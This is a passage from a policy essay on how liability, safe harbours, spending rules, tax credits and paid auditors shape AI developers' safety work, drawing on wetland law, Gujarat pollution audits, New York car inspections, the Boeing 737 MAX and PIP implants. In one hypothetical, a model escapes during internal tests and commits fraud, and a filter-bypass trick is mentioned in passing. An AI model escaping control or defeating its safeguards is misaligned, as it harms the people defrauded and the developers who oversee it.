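| Choice | Cost of the work | Expected fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $0 | $27 million | $27 million |
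| Superficial test by a contractor | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| Proper test | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

The fine makes the developer buy a test, but the developer buys the superficial one. To change that, the regulator would have to detect more than 30 per cent of superficial tests. It would need to look at how contractors did their work, because it would learn very little from proof that the developer had hired one. Inspectors whom the developer pays may not give the regulator the information it needs about that work.

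A fine can also change how people think about a rule. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) ran a 20-week field experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels for collecting a child more than ten minutes late, and the other four changed nothing. Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled and stayed high even after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

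A small fine did worse than no fine, perhaps because parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and came to see the extra time as something they could buy. Another explanation is that they learned from the fine how little would happen if they were late, when before they might have feared that the centre would turn their child away.

Findings from ten day-care centres may not apply to AI companies. The day-care fine was trivial, and a penalty of $1 million a day should deter some violations that a penalty of $1,000 would not. A company that compares costs may also have felt no guilt to begin with. The second explanation applies better to AI companies, because a company that doesn't know what a regulator will do may be more careful than one that can look up the maximum fine and budget for it.

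A developer also has reason to take care because it can't contract away bad publicity. Ramakrishnan quotes a claim that, according to several empirical studies, the reputational harm from a lawsuit deters companies more than the financial loss. He also cites research suggesting that negligence suits are especially good at exposing damaging facts, since the victim has to investigate what the company did. A developer could try to blame a careless contractor, but a trial would probably also reveal how much time the developer allowed for the work and what it did with the results.

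### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it meets a stated condition. Among AI policies, this comes closest to letting developers buy their way out of liability, because a developer pays for certification and its victims can then claim less from it or nothing at all. But the developer must also do whatever safety work the certificate requires, whereas a man who paid the $300 fee to avoid the draft in the American Civil War had to do nothing more.

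*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary safe harbour for developers. A government body would license several private organisations, each with its own standards, and developers could choose one to certify that they met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims when customers misuse their models. Ball wrote the proposal while he was a fellow at Fathom.

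A developer would lose the safe harbour by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that stopped complying. The safe harbour would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a model that escaped during internal tests. The private bodies would also have reason not to approve everyone, because the government could revoke a body's licence for negligence. All the developers that the body had certified would then lose their protection.

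The proposal rests partly on an analogy with telephone companies, which victims of telephone fraud cannot sue. The analogy is weaker for a model that helps to plan an attack. A telephone line only carries a criminal's words, while a model may supply knowledge the criminal lacked, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball's stronger argument is that the technology changes too fast for a central regulator to keep up, and that competing private bodies could try different methods.

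The effect on care depends on whether the certificate covers the danger. Suppose a certified developer learns that a new trick defeats its model's filter. A $5 million repair would cut the chance of a $2 billion cyberattack by half a percentage point, reducing expected harm by $10 million. A developer that expected to be liable would make the repair. The certified developer would save nothing in damages, so it would need another reason, such as fear of losing its certificate. The exception for gross negligence might also give it one, since it knew that the filter had failed. But that exception is much less of a threat to a developer that never looked for the trick.

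A safe harbour gives up less deterrence for the very largest harms than for harms the developer could pay for. If a developer has $5 billion and the harm is $200 billion, liability cannot make it take account of the other $195 billion, whereas certification might impose some tests in advance. Liability deters better when the developer could pay for the harm, so immunity removes the most deterrence there. One variant of the proposal would limit full protection to smaller harms, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that amount, a court might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, or the protection might end altogether. Ending the protection is best for deterrence, because the developer would keep its reason to prevent any disaster between $500 million and the value of its assets.

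### How California retreated from immunity

California considered a broader safe harbour in SB 813, which Fathom sponsored. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that, under the March 2025 version, certification by a private body would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Unlike Ball's proposal, that version would have covered harms that did not involve misuse and protected businesses that used a certified model as well as its developer.

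The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that certified companies would have little economic reason to do more than the certificate required. It gave the example of a company that buys a certified AI application for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one of the vehicles killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also saw a reason for companies not to examine certified products too closely, because a company that had found nothing wrong would be hard to accuse of causing harm on purpose.

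A group of academics and other experts supported the bill, arguing that independent bodies could keep standards up to date in a fast-moving field and would give companies a reason to follow them. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of trial lawyers, replied that a company could already offer its compliance with good standards in court as evidence of due care, while a victim could still show that the standards were too low. The lawyers' argument seems better, though their approach would leave a developer less certain of its protection and so less willing to pay for certification.

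By the committee's hearing in April 2025, the bill's author had agreed to replace the complete defence with a *rebuttable presumption* that a certified developer had taken due care. A victim could overcome it by introducing contrary evidence. This gave developers much less protection, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the bill through its versions, and the later ones omit the presumption. The weaker bill also won more support in the Senate, which had passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026 and approved the final version by 39 to 0 in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

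GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that became law. Under section 8898.4(b), if someone sues over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system, the fact that an auditor performed an audit in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Under the same section, failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability.

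The clause gives no immunity, and it does not specify which side an audit helps. It refers to an audit having taken place, without mentioning whether the company passed. A developer could present the audit as a sign of care, while a victim could point to problems that the auditor found and the developer did not fix. The clause also does not specify how much weight a judge or jury should give the audit. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

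Suppose the developer in the first example has a 60 per cent chance of losing a negligence case after a $10 billion harm, and an audit reduces that to 50 per cent. Before the audit, the $20 million test would save the developer $30 million in expected damages. After the audit, it would save $25 million, still more than the test costs. Under the complete defence in the original bill, the test would save nothing. If courts treat audits as modest evidence, California's final rule therefore removes much less deterrence than the original bill would have. If juries came to see an audit as proof of care, the effect would be closer to immunity.

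The companion law, AB 1405, makes it harder for a company to use an audit only for its defence. According to Mondaq's summary, an audit report must state the results, any measures to fix deficiencies, the limits of the audit, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If a victim's lawyers obtained them, they could find out what the company knew and when. These requirements make a clean report more believable, but they also give a company that expects a bad report some reason not to commission an audit, and neither law requires one.

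### When liability discourages a developer from looking

Ramakrishnan argues that a general weakness of liability is that it can give companies reason not to test their products. Testing may create evidence that a product causes harm and that the company knew of the danger. Victims can use the first to prove their case and the second to seek *punitive damages*, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. He draws on litigation over toxic substances, where manufacturers have had this incentive.

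A developer may prefer ignorance even when testing would make its model safer. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a certain flaw, which would give it a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A test would reveal the flaw, and the developer could then halve the risk but not remove it. If the disaster happened, a jury would award $1 billion against a developer that hadn't known of the flaw, and $2.5 billion against one that had known and released the model anyway. (These figures are invented.)

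The developer's expected damages are $1 million without the test and $1.25 million with it, and the developer must also pay for the test. Testing makes the public safer but leaves the developer worse off. The incentive to skip the test would disappear if the developer could remove the flaw cheaply, or if the jury gave it enough credit for having tested.

An outside tester can strengthen this fear, because people the developer does not employ will have a report of the finding. A developer worried about lawsuits might hire a firm that asks narrower questions, or ask for a spoken briefing instead of a written report. It would still be fully liable, but would be using the hire to limit what it could later be accused of knowing.

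The same fear could affect how a developer releases a model. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer can either let customers use a model through its own servers, which can log what they do, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Publishing carries more risk of misuse, but victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove which model the attacker had used. Because victims must prove causation, the developer has a reason to choose the more dangerous release.

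He doesn't think strict liability would solve the problem, because it would make evidence that a model causes harm even more costly to the developer. Under negligence, a developer must at least weigh the risk of creating such evidence against the risk of looking careless for not testing. He doesn't assume that AI companies act only out of self-interest, but he thinks it unwise to expect them to be much more selfless than other makers of dangerous products.

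Both Ramakrishnan and the California committee worry about companies that avoid finding things out, although one blames liability and the other immunity. In both cases the law treats a company more harshly for what it knew. A compulsory test by a competent outsider would help, because the developer could no longer choose ignorance. Ramakrishnan wants regulation in which the government or neutral experts ensure that developers investigate risks properly. He also suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that caused harm it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose. In the example above, if not looking also cost $2.5 billion after a disaster, the developer's expected damages without the test would be $2.5 million, twice the amount with it. It would then buy any test that cost less than $1.25 million.

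### When the rules bind only the companies downstream

A developer can also rely on its customers to make a model safe. Many businesses adapt general-purpose models for uses such as medical advice or banking, and a government could regulate those businesses but not the original developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that regulating only those businesses can make the final product less safe than having no rule.

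In their model, the regulator sets a minimum level of safety. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and a specialist company adapts the result for its own market. The two share the revenue on terms agreed beforehand. If the minimum applies only to the specialist, the developer can invest less in safety because it knows the specialist will have to make up any shortfall.

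For example, suppose that without any rule the developer would bring a product's safety to 6 on some scale and the specialist would raise it to 7. A new rule then requires the specialist to reach 6.5. The developer cuts its own work and stops at 3, and the specialist raises the product to 6.5 and goes no further. The specialist now does more safety work than before and complies with the law, but the product is less safe. (The scale and the numbers are invented.)

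The result depends on the rule being weak. A minimum of 9 would force the specialist to go beyond what the two companies would have achieved on their own. Laufer and colleagues also found that stronger and better-placed rules can leave both companies better off, because each can count on the other to do its share. Their findings are theoretical and do not measure how real developers behave.

A similar problem could arise when a developer hires an outside tester. The developer's own staff may search less carefully if they expect the tester to catch whatever they miss, and a tester with a week's access to the model is unlikely to compensate for that.

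## Could a developer pay money instead of doing the safety work?

A developer can most easily pay instead of doing the work when the duty is to spend a certain amount. If a law required a developer to put $100 million a year into safety research, a cheque to a university might count as much as salaries for its own staff. But spending money does not satisfy a duty to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen unless somebody runs the test.

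### Promises to spend a share

The best-known proposal for a spending share comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023), which called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. It cited estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The money would go to unsolved problems, such as understanding a model's inner workings and testing for dangerous capabilities. Developers would also have to prove that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, so the spending would not replace other duties.

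OpenAI had made a narrower promise three months earlier, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the use of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to that amount. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

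One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with most of the total in the fourth. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As an illustration, if the company's supply had doubled every year after that, 20 per cent of the original amount would have been 2.5 per cent of the supply three years later.

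A statute could fix the period and the baseline and let an inspector look at the accounts. It would still have to define safety research, which is harder. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could honestly record the same project as safety research or as product development.

### No current law sets a spending minimum

No known AI safety law in force requires a minimum level of safety spending, and no known law or bill would let a developer pay money instead of carrying out a safety duty. None of the state duties summarised in Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* is a duty to spend. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three rely on evaluating models and on government power to block dangerous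 ones.

When these proposals mention spending, they usually use it to decide which companies the rules cover. The FRONTIER Act as introduced does this, as does a draft federal bill from Anthropic. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft draws on a framework that would cover companies training very large models if they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research or earn more than $500 million a year from AI.

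The clearest exception is the Frontier AI Safety Act, a bill by California State Senator Josh Becker. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and submit to independent verification. If grants to outside researchers counted towards the percentage, a developer could meet that duty largely by funding others' work. KALW's description does not suggest that this would excuse the developer from any other duty.

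Outside the legislatures, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of compute for safety research that outsiders can see. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, would instead let a federal body limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the resources used to develop it. A developer could not satisfy such a limit by funding more safety work.

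Some proposals would charge developers a fee on top of their duties. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal AI charters would use charter fees to fund a new regulator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would pay the fee and still have to show that their high-risk systems were safe.

### Rewarding developers for spending more

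A tax credit for safety research also measures safety by money spent, but the government pays the developer instead of collecting from it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 per cent credit. The Treasury and the tax authorities would administer it, and it would expire after ten years. Eight kinds of work would qualify, including alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), security, data privacy and research on how people and AI systems work together. To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on such work than in the previous year, publish the findings except for sensitive details, and maintain a public safety policy.

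Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the credit with a fictional developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. It treats a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, the exemption saves the company only $2.1 million, whereas a true 25 per cent credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million.

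The rule about the previous year is meant to stop the government from paying for work that companies already do. But Haykel's example applies the 25 per cent to all qualifying research, not only to the increase. If the developer had spent $39 million the year before, a true credit would pay it $10 million for $1 million of additional research. A developer whose research budget grows every year anyway could collect the credit without changing its plans. Paying only for the increase would cost the government less, but companies that already spend heavily would have less reason to keep doing so.

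Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, defends safety credits by comparing them with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies tax relief for work on rare diseases. He argues that those companies already had money, and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He thinks the same could happen at AI companies, and says OpenAI left its Superalignment team with only 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute. He concedes that separating safety research from ordinary development is difficult, but thinks it would be irrational for companies to build elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies. This argument works better against deliberate fraud than against relabelling, because a company can call work it had already planned "safety research" without an elaborate scheme.

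Modelling suggests that governments get more from rewarding a result than from subsidising effort. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, considers companies that race to develop advanced AI and divide their resources between safety and performance. It compares three policies:

- a subsidy that companies can spend only on safety research
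- a subsidy on all spending for companies whose plans, in an outside auditor's judgement, will reach a set level of safety
- a penalty for companies that fall short of that level

All three promote safety better than a subsidy companies can spend as they like. The certified subsidy and the penalty can do significantly more than the plain safety subsidy, and at lower cost. One likely reason is that when safety research gets cheaper, a company can move some of its own money into performance, unless it has to reach a fixed level of safety. But the result depends on auditors being able to predict how safe a company's plans will make its system. If they can't, a company may need little more than a convincing budget to get certified.

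### Wetlands, where a company can pay and owe nothing more

American wetland law contains a true buy-out. Under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, a company that wants to fill in a marsh needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. It must avoid damage where it can, minimise the damage it can't avoid and compensate for whatever remains. A 2008 rule, 33 CFR Part 332, lets it compensate by restoring another wetland itself, by buying credits from a "mitigation bank" that restores wetlands for sale, or by paying an *in-lieu-fee programme*, in which a public agency or nonprofit spends the money on restoration.

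The payment transfers the whole duty to the programme, but the company stays responsible until it has secured the right number and type of credits and the Corps has written confirmation that the programme has accepted responsibility. If the new marsh later dries out, the programme has to deal with it. Unlike the fixed fee in the Civil War draft, this fee must reflect the full expected cost, including land, construction, monitoring, repairs and long-term care.

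A programme may sell a limited number of credits before it has restored anything. It must normally acquire land and finish the initial planting and earthworks by the third full growing season after its first such sale in an area. The original marsh can therefore disappear about three years before its replacement is planted, and the new wetland then takes many years to mature. If the programme misses the deadline, the Corps can give it more time or direct it to spend the money on other compensation.

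These controls followed years of complaints. In 2001 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that developers had paid in-lieu-fee programmes more than $64 million to compensate for damage to over 1,440 acres. Officials in 11 Corps districts said the programmes had replaced at least as many acres as the developers had damaged, but data from more than half of those districts did not support the claim. The same year, the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, recommended that replacement wetlands be in place by the time the damage occurs, and preferably earlier. In 2006 the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to phase out in-lieu fees, partly because of delays. The agencies kept the fees in the final rule, with the deadline and tighter control of the money.

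Companies that did the restoration themselves were not obviously more reliable. In 2005 the GAO examined 152 permits that made the company responsible for the work. The Corps had required monitoring reports for 89 of them, but its files showed that it had received reports for only 21 of those. Both GAO audits predate the 2008 rule, so they explain why the Corps tightened its controls but don't measure how well the present system works.

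The ecological results have been disappointing whichever way companies compensate. The National Research Council concluded that the permit system was failing to prevent a net loss of wetland functions such as filtering water and storing floodwater. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos et al., 2012) combined data from 621 restored or created wetlands around the world. Even after a century, measures of their plant and animal life averaged 26 per cent below those of comparable natural wetlands, a shortfall that counting acres would not reveal.

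### Three tests for a payment

The wetland programmes and the tax credit raise the same three questions about any payment that replaces a safety duty: whether the funded work would have happened without the payment, whether it is equivalent to what the payer owed, and whether it reduces the risk from the payer's own model.

Suppose a developer must run $10 million worth of biological tests on a new model. It offers to give university groups $15 million for alignment research if the regulator excuses it from the tests. (The figures are invented.) The offer looks generous, and the universities may well do excellent work.

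If the developer gave the same groups $12 million last year and had planned to do so again, only $3 million of the offer is new money. The regulator would give up $10 million of testing for $3 million of extra research. It could compare the offer with last year's donations, but would find it much harder to tell what the developer would have given without the deal.

Even if all $15 million were new, the regulator would have no good way to compare the research with the tests. A biological test gives evidence about one model before its release. An alignment project might produce a method that helps every developer, or a paper that nobody uses, and the regulator might not find out which for five years. Wetland officials have the easier job of comparing one marsh with another, and they have still struggled to make the replacement as good as the original.

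The offer also does nothing about the danger from the new model. If that model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it can do so on the day of release, while the university groups are still hiring. The research could reduce this risk only if it produced a safeguard in time and the developer installed it. Someone would then have to test the model to see whether the safeguard worked. Wetland restoration is different because a restored marsh upstream can hold back some of the floodwater that the lost marsh held.

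So the regulator should refuse the offer, even at $50 million. A bank statement would prove that the developer had paid, but the regulator would learn nothing about the model. The developer would also have less reason to look for dangers in its product, since it could pay a sum known in advance for permission not to look.

### The best case for payment

Some research would benefit every developer, but no single developer has enough reason to fund it. Suppose a better way to detect deception in AI models would cost $60 million to develop and be worth $25 million to each of six companies. It would be worth $150 million to them together, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $35 million while its competitors used the result for free. If each had to contribute $10 million, each would come out $15 million ahead. Arbel describes this problem for safety techniques in general, and it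 is a good reason for a compulsory levy.

Such research could substantially lower the risk of catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capabilities research, 45 per cent in serving customers and 5 per cent in safety research. What the laboratory learns about safety lowers every later risk, so early work is worth the most. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger starts lower. Customers receive 11.5 per cent less service over the period than they otherwise would. Gan stresses that these results come from a scenario built on judgements about risk and are not estimates of the real danger.

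The model also gives some support to a simple spending rule. Gan finds that little is lost by committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. But the laboratory in the model applies what it learns to its own systems, so the result is an argument for making developers do more safety research and gives them no reason to skip their tests.

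Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* proposes another way to fund shared work. Alongside a credit for safety research, the government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. This resembles a buy-out only if the developer faces no consequence beyond losing the tax benefit. If a regulator can still order the developer to fix its model, the lost benefit acts as a penalty that also funds public safety research.

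If a $10 million test of a nearly harmless model would prevent only $1 million of expected harm, and the same sum spent on research would prevent $50 million, an economist might still object that requiring the test is wasteful. But the regulator would first have to know that the model is nearly harmless. It may have good grounds to think so for a small update to a model that has already passed thorough tests, and could then accept less testing. For a new and more capable model, it would need the results of the test that the developer wants to pay to avoid.

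A fee might work better if it came after the safety work, as it does in wetland law. A company can't pay to fill in a marsh it could reasonably avoid, and it pays only for the damage left after it has reduced what it can. A developer could likewise have to test its model and reduce the dangers it finds, then pay into a research fund according to the remaining risk. It would need the test results to calculate the fee.

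## Can an inspector chosen and paid by the inspected company be trusted?

Illinois's audit law and the FRONTIER Act both let a developer choose its own auditor, so an auditor that reports problems risks losing the client.

Leniency can spread through a market where developers choose their auditors, even if nobody takes a bribe. Suppose there are three auditors, each of which believes in its methods. Two insist on seeing raw test results, and the third accepts the developer's summary. If developers prefer the third, it will win business from the other two, and after a few years most audits will be lenient even though no auditor has changed its methods. A ban on fees that depend on the result, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, does not prevent this by itself, because the developer can still hire a different auditor next year.

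Companies also hire and pay the firms that audit their accounts, rate their bonds and certify their food. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They then tested what happens when the audited party does not hire the auditor.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

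Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. Under the old system, the plant hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

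A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time), but plants reported paying an average of 24,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. An auditor could hardly have taken all the measurements at that price.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other half continued to hire their own auditors. The new system made four changes.

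| Change | How it worked | What it was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random | Stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Central payment | A common pool paid 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, whatever the auditor found | Cover the cost of real measurements and end the auditor's dependence on the plant |
| Repeat checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, half of them within ten days | Expose false readings |
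| Pay for accuracy, in the second year | The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Make honest work more profitable |

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of plants under the old system. The plants' own auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did.

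The false readings were bunched just below the limit. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the permitted level, where the colleges found only 19 per cent. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges did, probably because inventing a figure just under the limit cost less than measuring and documenting a very clean plant.

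Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut this to about 5 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at the plants where the researchers had assigned it. Replacing bad auditors with good ones therefore can't explain all of the improvement. These firms could report much more truthfully when the terms of their work changed, although some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

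Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few very high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

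The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because accurate audits reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of its actions against those polluting at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of its actions against those less than 50 per cent over it. Plants slightly above the limit therefore had little reason to fear an honest report.

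Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would work alone. An auditor could accept higher pay and still invent readings if nobody checked them, and a plant that could choose its auditor would still value a lenient one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which is some separate evidence that they helped. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else might have changed at the start of the second year. The experiment therefore does not show that a law requiring only random assignment would achieve the full results.

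The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period. About 30 per cent of plants in each group did not submit an audit in the first year, so better auditing did not stop plants from avoiding audits. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

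### Car inspections in New York

If customers can choose their inspector, adding more inspectors may make inspections worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 licensed private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state set the test fee, so facilities could not compete on price. Most also repaired cars, which made a loyal customer worth far more than the $11 or $27 fee. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same facility the next year.

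Each additional competing facility within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by roughly 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so an increase of this size means that one more competitor led inspectors to let through about one in 100 of the cars that should have failed. The first competitor had an effect about three times as large, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

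Cars near clusters of garages might have been cleaner, so Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's age, mileage, make and model, and for the neighbourhood. They also looked at facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's fleet. These facilities had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when competitors were nearby. Competition also did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

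New facilities, which had to win customers from established ones, responded about four times as strongly to competition as older facilities did. The state did act against the problem, and in 2010 it made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

The study is observational, so some unmeasured difference between neighbourhoods could explain part of the result. But the comparisons with fleets and luxury cars make leniency the most plausible explanation. The same problem could arise under proposals that rely on several private bodies competing to certify AI developers. Competition may produce better methods, but it also lets a developer leave a strict certifier for a more lenient one.

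### The Boeing 737 MAX

Sometimes the people who check a product work for its manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new aircraft design, but it delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. Boeing employees called authorised representatives judged on the FAA's behalf whether a design met the agency's rules. Boeing paid them, and they reported to Boeing managers.

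The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and could push the nose too high in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. The design Boeing first presented to the FAA used MCAS only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. MCAS also relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) describes this as contrary to an FAA requirement.

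Some FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. But the FAA engineers responsible for certification and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not, because Boeing had not sent them documents describing the change. The FAA had also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual while the training officials thought it would operate only in rare conditions.

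Boeing's representatives did not tell the FAA everything they knew about problems with MCAS. Business Jet Traveler, a trade magazine, reports that one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including the risks of repeated MCAS activation and a faulty sensor, but did not pass them on to the FAA. In an earlier simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, although federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Several representatives knew about the test and did not report it.

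They may have expected Boeing to fix the problems without the FAA's help. But in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

By then the FAA had few reasons to check Boeing's work itself. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the agency had delegated 87 per cent of the 737 Max's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

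The House committee's majority staff blamed both Boeing and the FAA in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and accused the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". That report came from one party's staff, but the transport department's inspector general also found serious faults in the process. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process, and that the FAA still significantly misunderstood MCAS, the aircraft's new flight-control software. A regulator can therefore misunderstand a critical system even when the company completes every required step.

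The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and give them direct access to its safety advisers. The Act also penalises managers who interfere with these employees' work. Before delegating approval of a new safety-critical design feature, the FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

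Congress kept delegation, probably because the FAA would have needed many more engineers to replace Boeing's. The new rules make it easier and safer for representatives to speak up, but Boeing still pays them.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. European law required it to get a certificate from a *notified body*, a private firm that a government has authorised to check medical devices. The manufacturer chose and paid this firm, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier.

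For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in the approved design. TÜV Rheinland announced each of its eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that an unusual number of implants had ruptured. A court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

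The certifier's task was narrower than many patients probably assumed. Under the EU directive then in force, it had to assess PIP's quality system, meaning the company's procedures for designing, making and checking implants. It also had to inspect the company periodically to see whether it followed them. Later rules for breast implants also required the certifier to examine the design file. The directive allowed surprise visits but did not require them.

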